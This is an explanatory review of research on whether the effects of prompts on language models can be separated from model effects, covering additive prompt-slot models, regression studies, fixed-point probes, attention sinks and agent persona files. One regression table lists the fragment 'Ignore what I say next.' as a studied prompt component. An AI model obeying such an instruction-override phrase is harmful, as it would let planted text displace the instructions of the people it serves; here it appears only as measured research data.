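An optimised prompt differs from an ordinary one in many ways at once, so a failed transfer doesn't show which words depended on the model. Researchers have had more success with much smaller changes. In *Model Hypnosis* (August 2026), Boix-Adsera and Tessler varied text unrelated to the question, such as the animals in a list, and found that the combined effect of the pieces was close to the sum of their individual effects.

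### A template with slots

Their prompts consist of a template with several slots, followed by a fixed question. Each slot takes one fragment of text from a fixed set. There were four kinds of template:

| What varies | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in a list | 10 | 200 |
| Wording of each sentence in a story | 20 | 10 |
| Typing errors in each sentence of the story | 20 | 6 |
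| Values in a block of technical metadata (JSON) | 12 | 6 |

The questions were whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious. Four templates and three questions make 12 settings. Each question has two permitted answers, and the readout ℓ(s) is the log-odds of one against the other when the slots hold the fragments s = (s₁, …, s_L). The fitted equation is

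ℓ(s) ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

where β₀ is a constant and β_i(u) is the effect of fragment u in slot i. The same animal can therefore have different effects in different positions. For the reworded story, 200 coefficients and a constant predict the log-odds of 10²⁰ possible versions.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted the equation separately to 16 models in non-reasoning mode, using 12,000 random prompts for each model and setting. They measured R², the share of the variance that the equation predicts, on prompts not used in the fitting. The median was about 0.75, with 90% of the values between 0.54 and 0.93 and a full range of roughly 0.3 to 0.99. Typing errors gave the lowest values on average and metadata the highest. The good fit for metadata is less impressive than it looks, because an additive equation always fits well when only one part matters, and on the question about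 numbers a single field, such as a priority of 5, can account for much of the effect.

The log-odds come directly from the model's probabilities for the two answers, so they have no sampling noise. The equation's prediction errors must therefore come from interactions between the fragments or from errors in the estimated coefficients. For the animal lists, which need about 2,000 coefficients, estimation error probably accounts for a noticeable part.

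Small effects can add up to a large one. Changing only the wording of a six-sentence story raised Qwen3-8B's probability of answering "yes" to the moral question from 6 to 99.93 per cent, a change of 10 in log-odds, or about 1.7 per sentence on average. The equation also still predicted well for prompts far outside the range of the random ones, a harder test than predicting more random prompts.

### What the sum leaves out

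To measure the interactions exactly, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave each of ten slots only two possible animals and ran all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists. Interactions among two or more slots account for the variance that the slots' main effects don't explain. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 16 draws of animals, main effects made up 87.3 per cent of the variance and interactions between pairs of slots made up another 9.5 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pair interactions together made up 95.2 per cent. The pattern was similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals, and for ten sentences with two wordings each.

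Even for animals, the equation's predictions were generally worse when Boix-Adsera and Tessler allowed the same animal to appear more than once in a list. The coefficients came from lists without repeats, and a second "dolphin" apparently doesn't have the same effect as the first.

They also tested whether the animals' effects depend on the surrounding text. They wrote the sentence containing the list in 16 ways and ran the same 1,000 lists with each. Rewording shifted the log-odds of every list up or down but seemed to leave the animals' effects unchanged, so the effects of the wording and the list also seemed to add together. The evidence is the slope of the line relating the log-odds to the animals' summed scores, which was almost the same for all 16 wordings, 0.44 to 0.46 in Qwen and 0.44 to 0.48 in Llama. This evidence is weaker if the scores were estimated separately for each wording,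 because the slopes could then match even if different animals mattered each time. Correlating the animals' scores between wordings would be a more direct test.

We can expect small changes to add up because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) mentions this as a possible explanation for a similar result. It can't be the whole explanation here, since the equation still works when the combined change is large. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports another regularity that may be related. A table of one model's scores for many responses to many prompts has low approximate rank, so a few numbers per prompt and per response nearly reproduce it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler leave the mechanism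 open.

### Every coefficient belongs to one model

None of this separates the prompt from the model. With the model m written in, the equation is

ℓ(m,s) ≈ β₀(m) + β₁(m,s₁) + … + β_L(m,s_L)

and m appears in every term. The equation separates the parts of a prompt from each other, within one row of the table of models and prompts. It could fit two models perfectly even if every fragment that pushed one towards "yes" pushed the other towards "no".

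An additive split between prompt and model needs the coefficients to be equal across models, β_i(m,u) = β_i(u). The fragments' effects then sum to a single prompt term b(s), and the models differ only in their constants. A looser condition allows each model its own sensitivity k(m):

ℓ(m,s) = β₀(m) + k(m) × b(s)

If every k(m) is positive, changing the prompt shifts all models in the same direction but by different amounts. This is weaker than the separability defined at the start, because describing each model now takes two numbers. It also allows rank reversals, since a more sensitive model can lead under one prompt and trail under another. But it would still give each prompt a direction and a relative strength that don't depend on the model.

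*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) provides data that can test both conditions. The researchers asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=". Before the question, they placed one of seven short instructions or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They gave both models all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the next token was "5" and divided it by the same model's probability of "5" when given the question alone.

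An additive equation explained 72 per cent of the variance in Mistral and 76 per cent in GPT-OSS (adjusted R²), so the parts of the prompt add up about equally well in both. But the coefficients differ:

| Fragment | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +0.176 | +0.130 |
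| 0+1=1 | −0.033 | +0.538 |
| 1+4=5 | +0.111 | +0.343 |
| 1+3=2 | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| 2+2=3 | −0.586 | −0.144 |

The two models' coefficients don't differ by a constant factor. GPT-OSS's coefficient is 1.7 times Mistral's for the wrong example 1+3=2, a quarter of Mistral's for 2+2=3, and has the opposite sign for the maths-expert instruction. Given the models' probabilities for the question alone (0.38 for Mistral and 0.22 for GPT-OSS), that instruction raised Mistral's probability of "5" by an average of about 2 percentage points and lowered GPT-OSS's by about 67.

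The two models' coefficients agree much more closely for the worked examples than for the instructions. Lauziere and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 for the ten examples, while the correlation calculated from their published coefficients for the seven instructions is 0.21. GPT-OSS may simply have been more likely to start its reply with words after some instructions, which this readout counts as failing to answer "5". The experiment also used only one arithmetic question. Still, the two additive fits were of similar quality but had very different coefficients, so a high R² within each model is weak evidence that prompt effects can be separated from model effects.

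Oyama and colleagues measured how the probabilities that 552 open models gave to a fixed set of responses changed when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, repeated the prompt, or did both. In each model, the effect of doing both was close to the sum of the separate effects. The median error was 6 per cent, but this is relative to a length that includes the model's distance from the average model, so the error relative to the effect itself could be larger. For the average log-probability of the responses, the sum and the joint effect correlated at 0.987 across models. For changes in scores on five tasks, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.92.

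If each change to the prompt had the same effect on all 552 models, there would be no variation across models to correlate. The correlation of 0.987 is therefore evidence that effects add up within the prompt, and evidence against an additive split between prompt and model. Oyama and colleagues suggest that the effect measured on one model might predict the effect on another, but they did not test this.

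### How much of a cue's effect carries over

For each of the 16 models and each setting, Boix-Adsera and Tessler took two prompts from opposite ends of that model's range and checked whether the other 15 models put them in the same order. Most pairs of models agreed on the order, especially pairs from the same family. The agreement was significantly better than chance for animal lists and for some settings with reworded sentences or metadata, but they do not list typing errors among the cues that transferred.

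This test measures only direction, and two models can pass it even if they resemble each other only weakly. Suppose their coefficients are normally distributed and correlate at 0.1, so that they share 1 per cent of their variance. For the 20-sentence story, the prompts from the ends of one model's range would still come out in the right order on the other model about 84 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about 98 per cent. The small agreement in each sentence adds up over 20 sentences, while the disagreements partly cancel. The result is therefore compatible with the 9 per cent of shared variance that Chlenski and colleagues found for single instructions.

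The size of the transferred effect is more informative. If coefficients were equal across models, the gap in log-odds between the two prompts would be the same on both models. If they were equal up to a factor, the ratio of the second model's gap to the first's would be k(second)/k(first). Running the test in the other direction would give the inverse, so the two ratios would multiply to 1. If the coefficients only correlate at ρ, both ratios shrink and their product is about ρ². Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe the average ratio as "generally positive", which supports a shared component but not equality up to a factor. They fitted coefficients for the same fragments on all 16 models, so correlating those coefficients directly would show whether that equality holds.

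The published examples fit a partial overlap between models. On the moral question, the ten-animal lists that moved Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B furthest towards "no" both contain the echidna, the guinea pig and the red panda. Two random lists from the pool of 200 would share an animal about half the time or less. But the blue whale is in Qwen2.5-32B's list for "no" and in Qwen3-8B's list for "yes".

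Boix-Adsera and Tessler suspect that the shared part reflects real associations in text, so that a cue is weakly related to one of the answers and different models learn the same relation. That would explain why the effects of animals carry over between models better than the effects of typing errors, which may depend more on how each model splits misspelt words into tokens. They say the idea needs further research.

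Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, compared cue effects across models directly, but with much noisier data. He added random subsets of 100 adjectives to the instructions for 285 multiple-choice questions and estimated each adjective's contribution to the accuracy of five models. The adjectives' rankings by size of effect were almost unrelated between model families, with correlations such as 0.12 and −0.04. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.44, yet "academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and among the most harmful for GPT-4o mini.

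These near-zero correlations are weak evidence that models differ, because a single model's rankings on two benchmarks were just as unrelated (0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3 70B). Either the effects depend on the questions as much as on the model or the estimates are mostly noise. The reversal for "academic" is also fragile, since its effect on GPT-4o mini went from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points when Malmqvist moved the instruction to the end of the prompt.

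### One term for the template and one for the question

The idea of adding up a prompt's parts on the log-odds scale is older than these studies. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, treats a benchmark prompt as a template filled with a test question. In its simplest form,

log-odds that template i gets question j right = t(i) − d(j)

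where t(i) is the quality of the template and d(j) the difficulty of the question. This is the Rasch model, which the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests, with the template in place of the test-taker. More elaborate versions predict t(i) from the template's text or punctuation. The language model doesn't appear in the equation because each fit concerns only one.

The purpose is to save computation. If a template's advantage is the same on every question, a few answers per template are enough to estimate its score on the whole test. On MMLU, PromptEval could estimate the spread of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as running two templates in full. The equation doesn't have to be exact for this to work, since errors on individual questions partly cancel in a total score.

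Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 models, which shows whether t(i) carries over from one model to another. They used Kendall's W to measure how similar the models' rankings of the templates were in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The highest value was about 0.25. By the conversion used for Cao, Cai and colleagues' rankings, this equals an average correlation of only 0.20 between two models.

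For most models, a template's quality also varied by subject. The average correlation between two subjects' rankings of the templates was 0.44 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B but 0.09 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Noise lowers both figures, because an average subject has only about 250 questions. But the additive form seems to be a convenient approximation within a subject, and t(i) should not be read as a general property of the template, or even of the template on one model.

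### Sets of words

A prompt's score can always be written as an exact sum if the sum includes enough interactions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a sum in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They take the log-odds of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and assign a part of it to every set of words in the question and options. To find the part that belongs to a set, they mask words and compare the scores. For two words a and b it is

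I(a,b) = v(a,b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the score when only the words in brackets are visible. This is the difference of differences from the two-by-two table. Larger sets follow the same pattern, with 2ᵏ scores for a set of k words. The parts always add up to the full score because there are as many of them as there are ways to mask the words, so the exact sum is not evidence about how the model works.

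The evidence comes from changing the template around the question, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". If the effects of template and question simply added together, as the Rasch form assumes, the change would add the same amount to every masked version. That amount would cancel in the formula, and every set of words would keep its value. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the set {lay, eggs} barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but {NOT, lay, eggs, dogs} fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

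Among the sets with substantial values, Qin and colleagues called a set stable if its value kept the same sign and neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. When the new template changed the model's answer, about half the sets changed sign and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent were stable. Most sets were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the template had no effect, or only an additive one.

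This seems to conflict with the animal lists, where rewording the surrounding text only shifted the constant. Differences between the experiments could explain this. The animals were irrelevant to the question, whereas the words in Qin and colleagues' prompts determine the correct answer. Masking also produces sentence fragments unlike anything a user would write, and the models may react to these erratically.

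Small sets of words were more stable than large ones, which Qin and colleagues take to mean that models handle simple patterns more reliably. Part of the difference probably comes from how a set's value is calculated. If a new template changes every masked score by a small independent amount with standard deviation σ, the value of a set of k words changes by about 2^(k/2) × σ, or 2σ for two words and 16σ for eight, even if the model treats both sets equally reliably.

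Qin and colleagues measured the average relative change in 50 open models and found that it was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models, and when the prompt included worked examples. This measure ignores direction, so it is not the sensitivity k(m). Two models could have the same score even if the same change of template strengthens a set of words in one and weakens it in the other.

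## Fixed points of next-token prediction: the proposed factors that failed

Most of the readouts so far were task scores, and Hua and colleagues showed that a prompt can change such a score just by changing the format of the answer. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (August 2026), Vera Zúñiga looked for an interaction between prompt and model in a readout that involves no task.

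The procedure gives a model two tokens and takes the most likely next token. It then drops the older of the two tokens, adds the new one and repeats. Suppose the start is "blue seven" and the most likely next token is a line break. The input becomes "seven" and a line break, which might lead to another line break. If the most likely token after two line breaks is a third, every later token is also a line break, and the line break is a *fixed point*. A different start, "red of", might lead to "the", then "first", then "of" and then "the" again, so the sequence repeats "of the first" forever.

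Every start ends in a loop of some length, because the number of token pairs is finite and the same pair always leads to the same next token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this formally. A fixed point is a loop of length one. Vera Zúñiga used 96 random starts for each model and measured the share that ended on a fixed point. If 60 starts end on a fixed point, like "blue seven", and 36 end in longer loops, like "red of", the share is 0.625. To test a prompt, Zúñiga put it in front of the two tokens at every step and ran the procedure again.

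This readout has no right answers, no required format and no random sampling of tokens. If a prefix affects it differently on different models, the cause must lie in the probabilities the models assign to the next token, not in how well they follow instructions or whether scoring software misreads their answers. Some uncertainty remains because the 96 starts are a random sample, and a share of one half has a standard error of about 0.05. Vera Zúñiga therefore counted a change only if it exceeded both 0.04 and twice the range between repeated samples of starts.

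### The size of the effect

A chat template is the set of special markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Adding a nine-token template lowered one model's fixed-point share from 0.948 to 0.000. In another case, adding nine tokens of ordinary prose lowered the share from 0.714 to 0.005.

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) also sorts models into four structural classes. A model is a *funnel* if at least 30 per cent of starts reach a fixed point and at least 30 per cent end at the same token. A model has no fixed-point structure if at most 10 per cent of starts reach a fixed point. A *fragmented* model has many fixed points, each attracting less than 20 per cent of starts. The remaining models are borderline.

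The nine-token template changed the model's class, but instruction tuning, a much larger intervention, left another model's class unchanged. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests. It raised that model's score by 60.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Vera Zúñiga concludes that the readout does not respond to just any change.

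That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven. It rests on one pair of models, and the classes are so broad that a funnel's share could fall from 0.95 to 0.35 without a change of class. The paper does not report how far the share moved after instruction tuning.

### Prefix length

If a prefix works simply by adding context, a longer one should have a larger effect. Vera Zúñiga tested this with four conditions, which gave the following shares on one model:

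| Prefix | Tokens | Fixed-point share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.948 |
| Beginning-of-sequence token | 1 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary prose | 9 | 1.000 |
| Chat template | 9 | 0.000 |

The beginning-of-sequence token is a special token that developers of many models place before every text. Adding it almost eliminated the fixed points. The prose restored them, and the template removed them again. Vera Zúñiga rejects length as the explanation because the share of fixed points does not rise or fall steadily as length increases. The same was true of three of the four models whose shares varied enough to judge.

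The last two rows are even stronger evidence for this model. The prose and the template have the same number of tokens, but their shares are at opposite ends of the range, so no function of length can fit both values.

### Five withdrawn claims

Vera Zúñiga then proposed five other regularities and withdrew each one after the next round of experiments:

| Proposed regularity | What it predicted | What overturned it |
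|---|---|---|
| Prose differs from markup | The two kinds of text have different effects, in a direction that depends on the model | Models whose shares started in the middle of the range |
| One universal direction | Every prefix lowers the share | Seven more models, two of which moved both ways |
| No text raises two models | A text that raises the share on one model will not raise it on another | A larger collection of texts |
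| Two-way movement is a property of the model | Some models can move up and down, while others move only one way | A wider class of texts |
| Instruction-tuned models resist | No text raises the share on an instruction-tuned model | One more text |

The claim about a universal direction came from 18 comparisons, all downward, on only two models. The last claim failed by the narrowest margin. Two instruction-tuned models had resisted every text, and Vera Zúñiga preregistered the prediction that they would continue to. But the opening lines of a C program then raised the share on one of them, Google's gemma-2-2b-it, from 0.714 to 0.917.

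From these failures he concludes that a proposed factor should be accepted only if it holds up on additional models or texts that the researcher committed to before looking for a pattern. This is a good safeguard against mistaking chance patterns in small samples for real ones. Under a related rule, he did not accept another pattern, even though it met the threshold he had set in advance. Texts with heavy markup raised the share in 7 of 18 cases and prose in 3 of 18, but one of the three models showed the opposite pattern.

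The criterion is less useful for measuring tendencies. Most of the withdrawn claims were universal statements, which a single exception can refute, whereas a main effect is an average and allows exceptions. In the largest comparison, with six models and twelve texts, a prefix raised the share in 1 of 24 cases with instruction-tuned models and 11 of 48 with the others. A rule that prefixes never raise the share is false, but it held in 60 of the 72 cases. Vera Zúñiga declines to treat the difference between 1 in 24 and 11 in 48 as a finding, because the 24 cases come from only two models. He does not estimate how much of the variation a general downward effect would explain.

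### One prefix, opposite directions

For the clearest test, Vera Zúñiga chose six models whose shares had room to move both ways and gave them all the same prefix, nine tokens from a table of contents:

| Model | No prefix | Table-of-contents prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 | +0.765 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 | +0.672 |
| pythia-410m-deduped | 0.427 | 0.016 | −0.411 |
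| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 | −0.510 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 | −0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 | −0.568 |

Even the smallest of these changes is about eight standard errors. In a standard decomposition of the variance between the twelve cells, the model accounts for 26 per cent, the prefix for 2 per cent and their interaction for 72 per cent. In the creativity study, the interaction accounted for 13 per cent of the variance between cells in originality. The 72 per cent is not typical of prefixes, however. This prefix raised the share on two of the six models, while the twelve texts in the larger comparison raised it on an average of one model in six.

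Vera Zúñiga does not ask whether another scale could remove the interaction, but the published values show that none could. The same prefix raises the share on Falcon3 and lowers it on Pythia, so no additive split fits these models on any common scale, and neither does a product of positive factors.

A product could still work if a model's factor can be negative. Each model would have a sensitivity k(m), the prefix would have a strength d(q), and the change on the chosen scale would be k(m) × d(q). Falcon3 and Minerva would have sensitivities of the opposite sign to the other four. With only one prefix, nothing can contradict this description. Vera Zúñiga also reports a second prefix from the same source for two of the models:

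| Model | No prefix | First prefix | Second prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.979 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both models fall under the first prefix, so their sensitivities must have the same sign. Under the second prefix, Qwen1.5 rises and SmolLM falls, so the signs must differ. This contradiction rules out a single product, even with negative factors. This argument is again an inference from Vera Zúñiga's numbers. He concludes, less formally, that the direction depends on the combination of prefix and model.

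Both arguments are weaker because each model's tokenizer cut the prefix to nine tokens, so the models received slightly different amounts of the same text. A single token can move this readout across most of its range, though it would hardly matter for most others. Giving every model the same characters would remove this doubt. Also, every reversal in these tables is between a prefix and no prefix, and people using a model never encounter the no-prefix condition. The published values contain no clear reversal between two different prefixes.

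The ranking of the models changes too: Falcon3 has the lowest share without a prefix and the second highest with it. An earlier study suggests that rankings are more stable when only the measurement procedure changes. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring, had a model replace them one at a time, and recorded the share of the ring that the most common token occupied at the end. Rankings of ten models by this share correlated at 0.75 across six combinations of window size and temperature. When he added a chat template, rankings on the same kind of measure correlated at only 0.40 and 0.30 with those without it.

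### Attention sinks

The best-known account of how an early token can affect everything after it concerns attention. To process a token, a model takes weighted averages of information from that token and the ones before it, and each set of weights must add up to 1. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that much of the weight goes to the first few tokens, which they called attention sinks, even when those tokens are irrelevant. They proposed that the weight has to go somewhere when nothing in the earlier text is needed, and the first tokens are available to all later ones.

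In one experiment, Llama-2-13B processed a long book with access only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens of the book as well as the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. The position of the first four tokens therefore mattered much more than their content.

If the first token's main role is to absorb surplus attention, one might expect an added BOS token to affect all models in the same direction. It raised Falcon3's fixed-point share from 0.214 to 0.906 and lowered the share on other models almost to zero. Vera Zúñiga checked whether the strength of the sink could explain the difference:

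| Model | Change in sink strength | Change in fixed-point share | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | +0.040 | +0.693 | yes |
| Minerva-3B-base | +0.068 | −0.323 | no |
| pythia-410m-deduped | −0.020 | −0.422 | yes |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +0.030 | −0.510 | no |
| SmolLM-1.7B | +0.148 | −0.562 | no |

The directions agree on two of the five models, about what chance would produce, which rules out a rule that holds for every model. The opposite prediction, that a stronger sink lowers the share, would be right on three, which is also about chance. But five models are too few to rule out a looser connection, since a predictor that was right 70 per cent of the time would still get two or fewer right about one time in six.

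The two columns also seem to have different baselines. The sink column compares BOS with an ordinary token in the same position, whereas the changes in share appear to be measured against having no prefix. SmolLM's fall of 0.562, for example, equals its entire share without a prefix. A better test would use the same baseline for both.

Vera Zúñiga suggests that the account fails here because the starts are random pairs of tokens, unlike anything in normal text. He measured sinks in texts of 2 to 512 tokens. In real text of eight tokens or more, BOS did not weaken the sink on any model with a clear result, but in random text it weakened the sink on some models at every length. He therefore concludes that the probe falls outside the conditions the account describes, not that it refutes the account. Length may still be part of the reason, because the result for real text begins at eight tokens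 and the readout uses two.

Adding a prefix raises the fixed-point share on one model and lowers it on the other five, and random starts don't explain this difference. When Vera Zúñiga replaced the random starts with adjacent pairs from real text, the share still moved in the same direction on each model, rising to 0.964 on the first and falling on the others.

BOS can also improve one model's predictions on ordinary text and worsen another's, even when it strengthens the sink in both. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction loss, where lower is better, on web text with and without the token. BOS improved the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.79 to 2.66 and worsened that of Mistral-7B from 2.39 to 2.44. Removing BOS reduced the proportion of attention heads (the components that compute the weighted averages) with a strong sink from 94 to 89 per cent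 in Llama and from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral.

Peng and colleagues also point out that Qwen and Pythia models, unlike Llama and Mistral, do not begin their sequences with BOS, so the added token was an unusual way to start a text for two of the five models in the table above. Position is not the whole explanation either. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that moved BOS to the middle of a text. A sink still formed at BOS, and another formed at the first position, whatever token was there.

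A result about repeated tokens shows why having no prefix is so unusual. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found strong attention sinks in random text, but none in Mistral and LLaMA models when the input was one token repeated many times. They proved that on such input, a model with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, has the same internal state at every position, because any weighted average of identical information is identical too.

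The six models in the prefix experiment use rotary encoding, so without a prefix each must make exactly the same prediction after two line breaks as after one, however attention is distributed. The line break is then a fixed point exactly when the most likely next token after a single line break is another line break. Putting any different token in front makes the two positions distinguishable, so the prediction can depend on the repetition. Gu and colleagues do not discuss fixed points, but this consequence of their proof helps explain why adding even one token can have such a large effect. It does not explain why the effect is upward on some models and downward on others.

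### Where the sequences end

In a note added just before submission, Vera Zúñiga describes a sixth proposal. The prefix might determine which token the sequences head for, and the model might determine whether that token repeats itself. In symbols,

share(m,p) ≈ Σ_t arrive(p,t) × stay(m,t)

where arrive(p,t) is the proportion of starts that end at token t under prefix p, and stay(m,t) is 1 if t repeats itself on model m and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all tokens, so it can produce patterns that a single product cannot. If the second prefix led to a token that repeats itself on Qwen1.5 but not on SmolLM, one share would rise and the other would fall. This would be a real separation, since one list of numbers would belong to the prefix and the other to the model.

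The companion census of September 2026 shows why the idea is attractive. It covers 17 models without any prefix. Their classes were the same for two different sets of random starts, and eight of them were funnels. Two families of models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, learned from the same collection of text, The Pile:

| Model | Commonest endpoint | Starts ending there | Fixed-point share |
|---|---|---|---|
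| Pythia 70M | line break | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Pythia 160M | line break | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Pythia 410M | line break | 0.453 | 0.458 |
| Pythia 1B | line break | 0.406 | 0.365 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | "side" | 0.464 | 0.052 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | line break | 0.536 | 0.000 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | line break | 0.594 | 0.036 |

On six of the seven models, sequences end at a line break more often than at any other token. In the Pythia models the line break then repeats itself, while in GPT-Neo other tokens usually follow it before it returns. Vera Zúñiga therefore describes the fixed-point share as roughly the proportion of starts that reach the most common endpoint if that endpoint repeats itself, and roughly zero if it doesn't.

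The formula is true almost by definition, because a fixed point is a token that repeats itself. The informative finding is that models can reach the same token but differ in whether they keep repeating it. Neither the training text nor the size of the model explains this difference, since GPT-Neo 125M and Pythia 160M are similar in both respects but belong to different classes. Vera Zúñiga does not identify a factor that explains it.

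The models no longer shared one destination when Vera Zúñiga added prefixes. Of the nine models he tested with each prefix, at most four had the same most common endpoint. The destination therefore depends on the model as well as the prefix, so arrive(p,t) has to become arrive(m,p,t), which no longer separates the prompt's effect from the model's. One case also contradicted the rest of the proposal, because a model's share rose to 0.995 under a prefix that never made the predicted token its own most likely successor. Vera Zúñiga had registered this wider set of tests before he thought of the proposal, so its failure meets his own criterion.

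### Short windows and small models

These results apply only to very short inputs. Vera Zúñiga repeated the procedure without a prefix, using the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens to predict the next one. With two tokens, the six models had fixed-point shares between 0.22 and 0.70. With 16, the share was exactly zero for four models and at most 0.10 for a fifth. Where no fixed points remain, a prefix has no fixed-point structure to change, so the method cannot show how a system prompt would affect a long conversation.

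The effect of the prefix weakened on five of the six models when the window grew from two tokens to four. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the change rose from 0.521 to 0.547, but the model's fixed points had largely disappeared by eight tokens. The prefix experiment also used only small models, with three billion parameters or fewer, and texts from three English sources.

The readout is deterministic only at a fixed numerical precision. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) entered each token twice and recorded the most likely next token whenever it differed from the one entered. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed the result for 2 per cent of tokens on one model and 80 per cent on another. Most of these changes occurred at near-ties, where a tiny rounding error can decide which token has the highest probability. Some apparent differences between models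 could therefore come from how they were run.

### Paraphrase chains

Another study of repeated generation seems to contradict these results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous round's output. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar versions. Texts two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.60 on Llama3-70B and 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means identical.

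The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched between four models within a chain. Llama3-8B also assigned increasingly high probabilities to the other models' paraphrases over the rounds. Wang and colleagues concluded that attractors, the states a chain settles into, "are not confined to a single model's parameter space". If so, the model would have little effect on where a chain ends up.

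Vera Zúñiga replies that the two studies measure different things. In the paraphrase chains, models rewrite whole texts, with random sampling and an instruction in every round, and the chains settle into alternating between two versions. Switching models within one chain also differs from giving separate models the same prompt and comparing the results. He suggests that the models may share a way of carrying out the instruction, and that this could be tested with base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction and tried other tasks, such as translation and polishing. The alternation persisted, but all their models were instruction-tuned.

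Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, come closer to the missing comparison by running instruction-tuned models separately with the same paraphrasing prompt and no sampling. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Both models entered a loop of length two almost at once, but the loops shared no sentences. Geng and colleagues found such differences between models across their experiments. Instruction-tuned models may therefore share a general tendency to fall into short loops, while the sentences in the loop depend on the model.

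## Persona and memory files: moving an agent's character to another model

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and work on a task over many steps. Many agents also have files that describe their character and their past. *SemaClaw* (2026) presents a system in which SOUL.md contains the agent's role, style and standing constraints, and MEMORY.md contains knowledge from earlier sessions. The software puts both files into the prompt each time it calls the model. When operators replace the model, they usually keep the files and expect the agent to behave as before. In effect, they assume that its character comes from the prompt.

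When the model stays the same, the persona and memory files carry much of an agent's character. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents that all ran on one Qwen model, and swapped either the personas or the memories of 20 pairs. Either swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's. Swapping both should move it the whole way, since nothing else distinguishes two agents on the same model. The separate effects add up to more than 100 per cent, so they seem to overlap. That would make sense, because each agent's persona influences the memories it writes.

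These swaps compare cells within one row of the table of models and prompts. Given the same set of personas, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more long-term partners than agents running on Qwen.

### Splitting an agent into three parts

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested directly what happens when an operator changes the model and keeps the files. They write an agent as

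A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ the external state (here the persona and memories) and P the protocol, meaning the task, its rules and the format of the conversation. Σ and P are both parts of the prompt as defined at the start. The notation helps to keep two claims apart. Files can improve an agent's behaviour on every model without making the models behave alike, and only the latter would preserve the agent's character through a change of model.

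The persona described an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, explains its refusals, documents its reasoning and sees pressure as "a signal, not a command". The memories recorded three occasions when the agent had followed the rules despite a manager's request, a colleague's remark that everyone else skipped a step, and a deadline.

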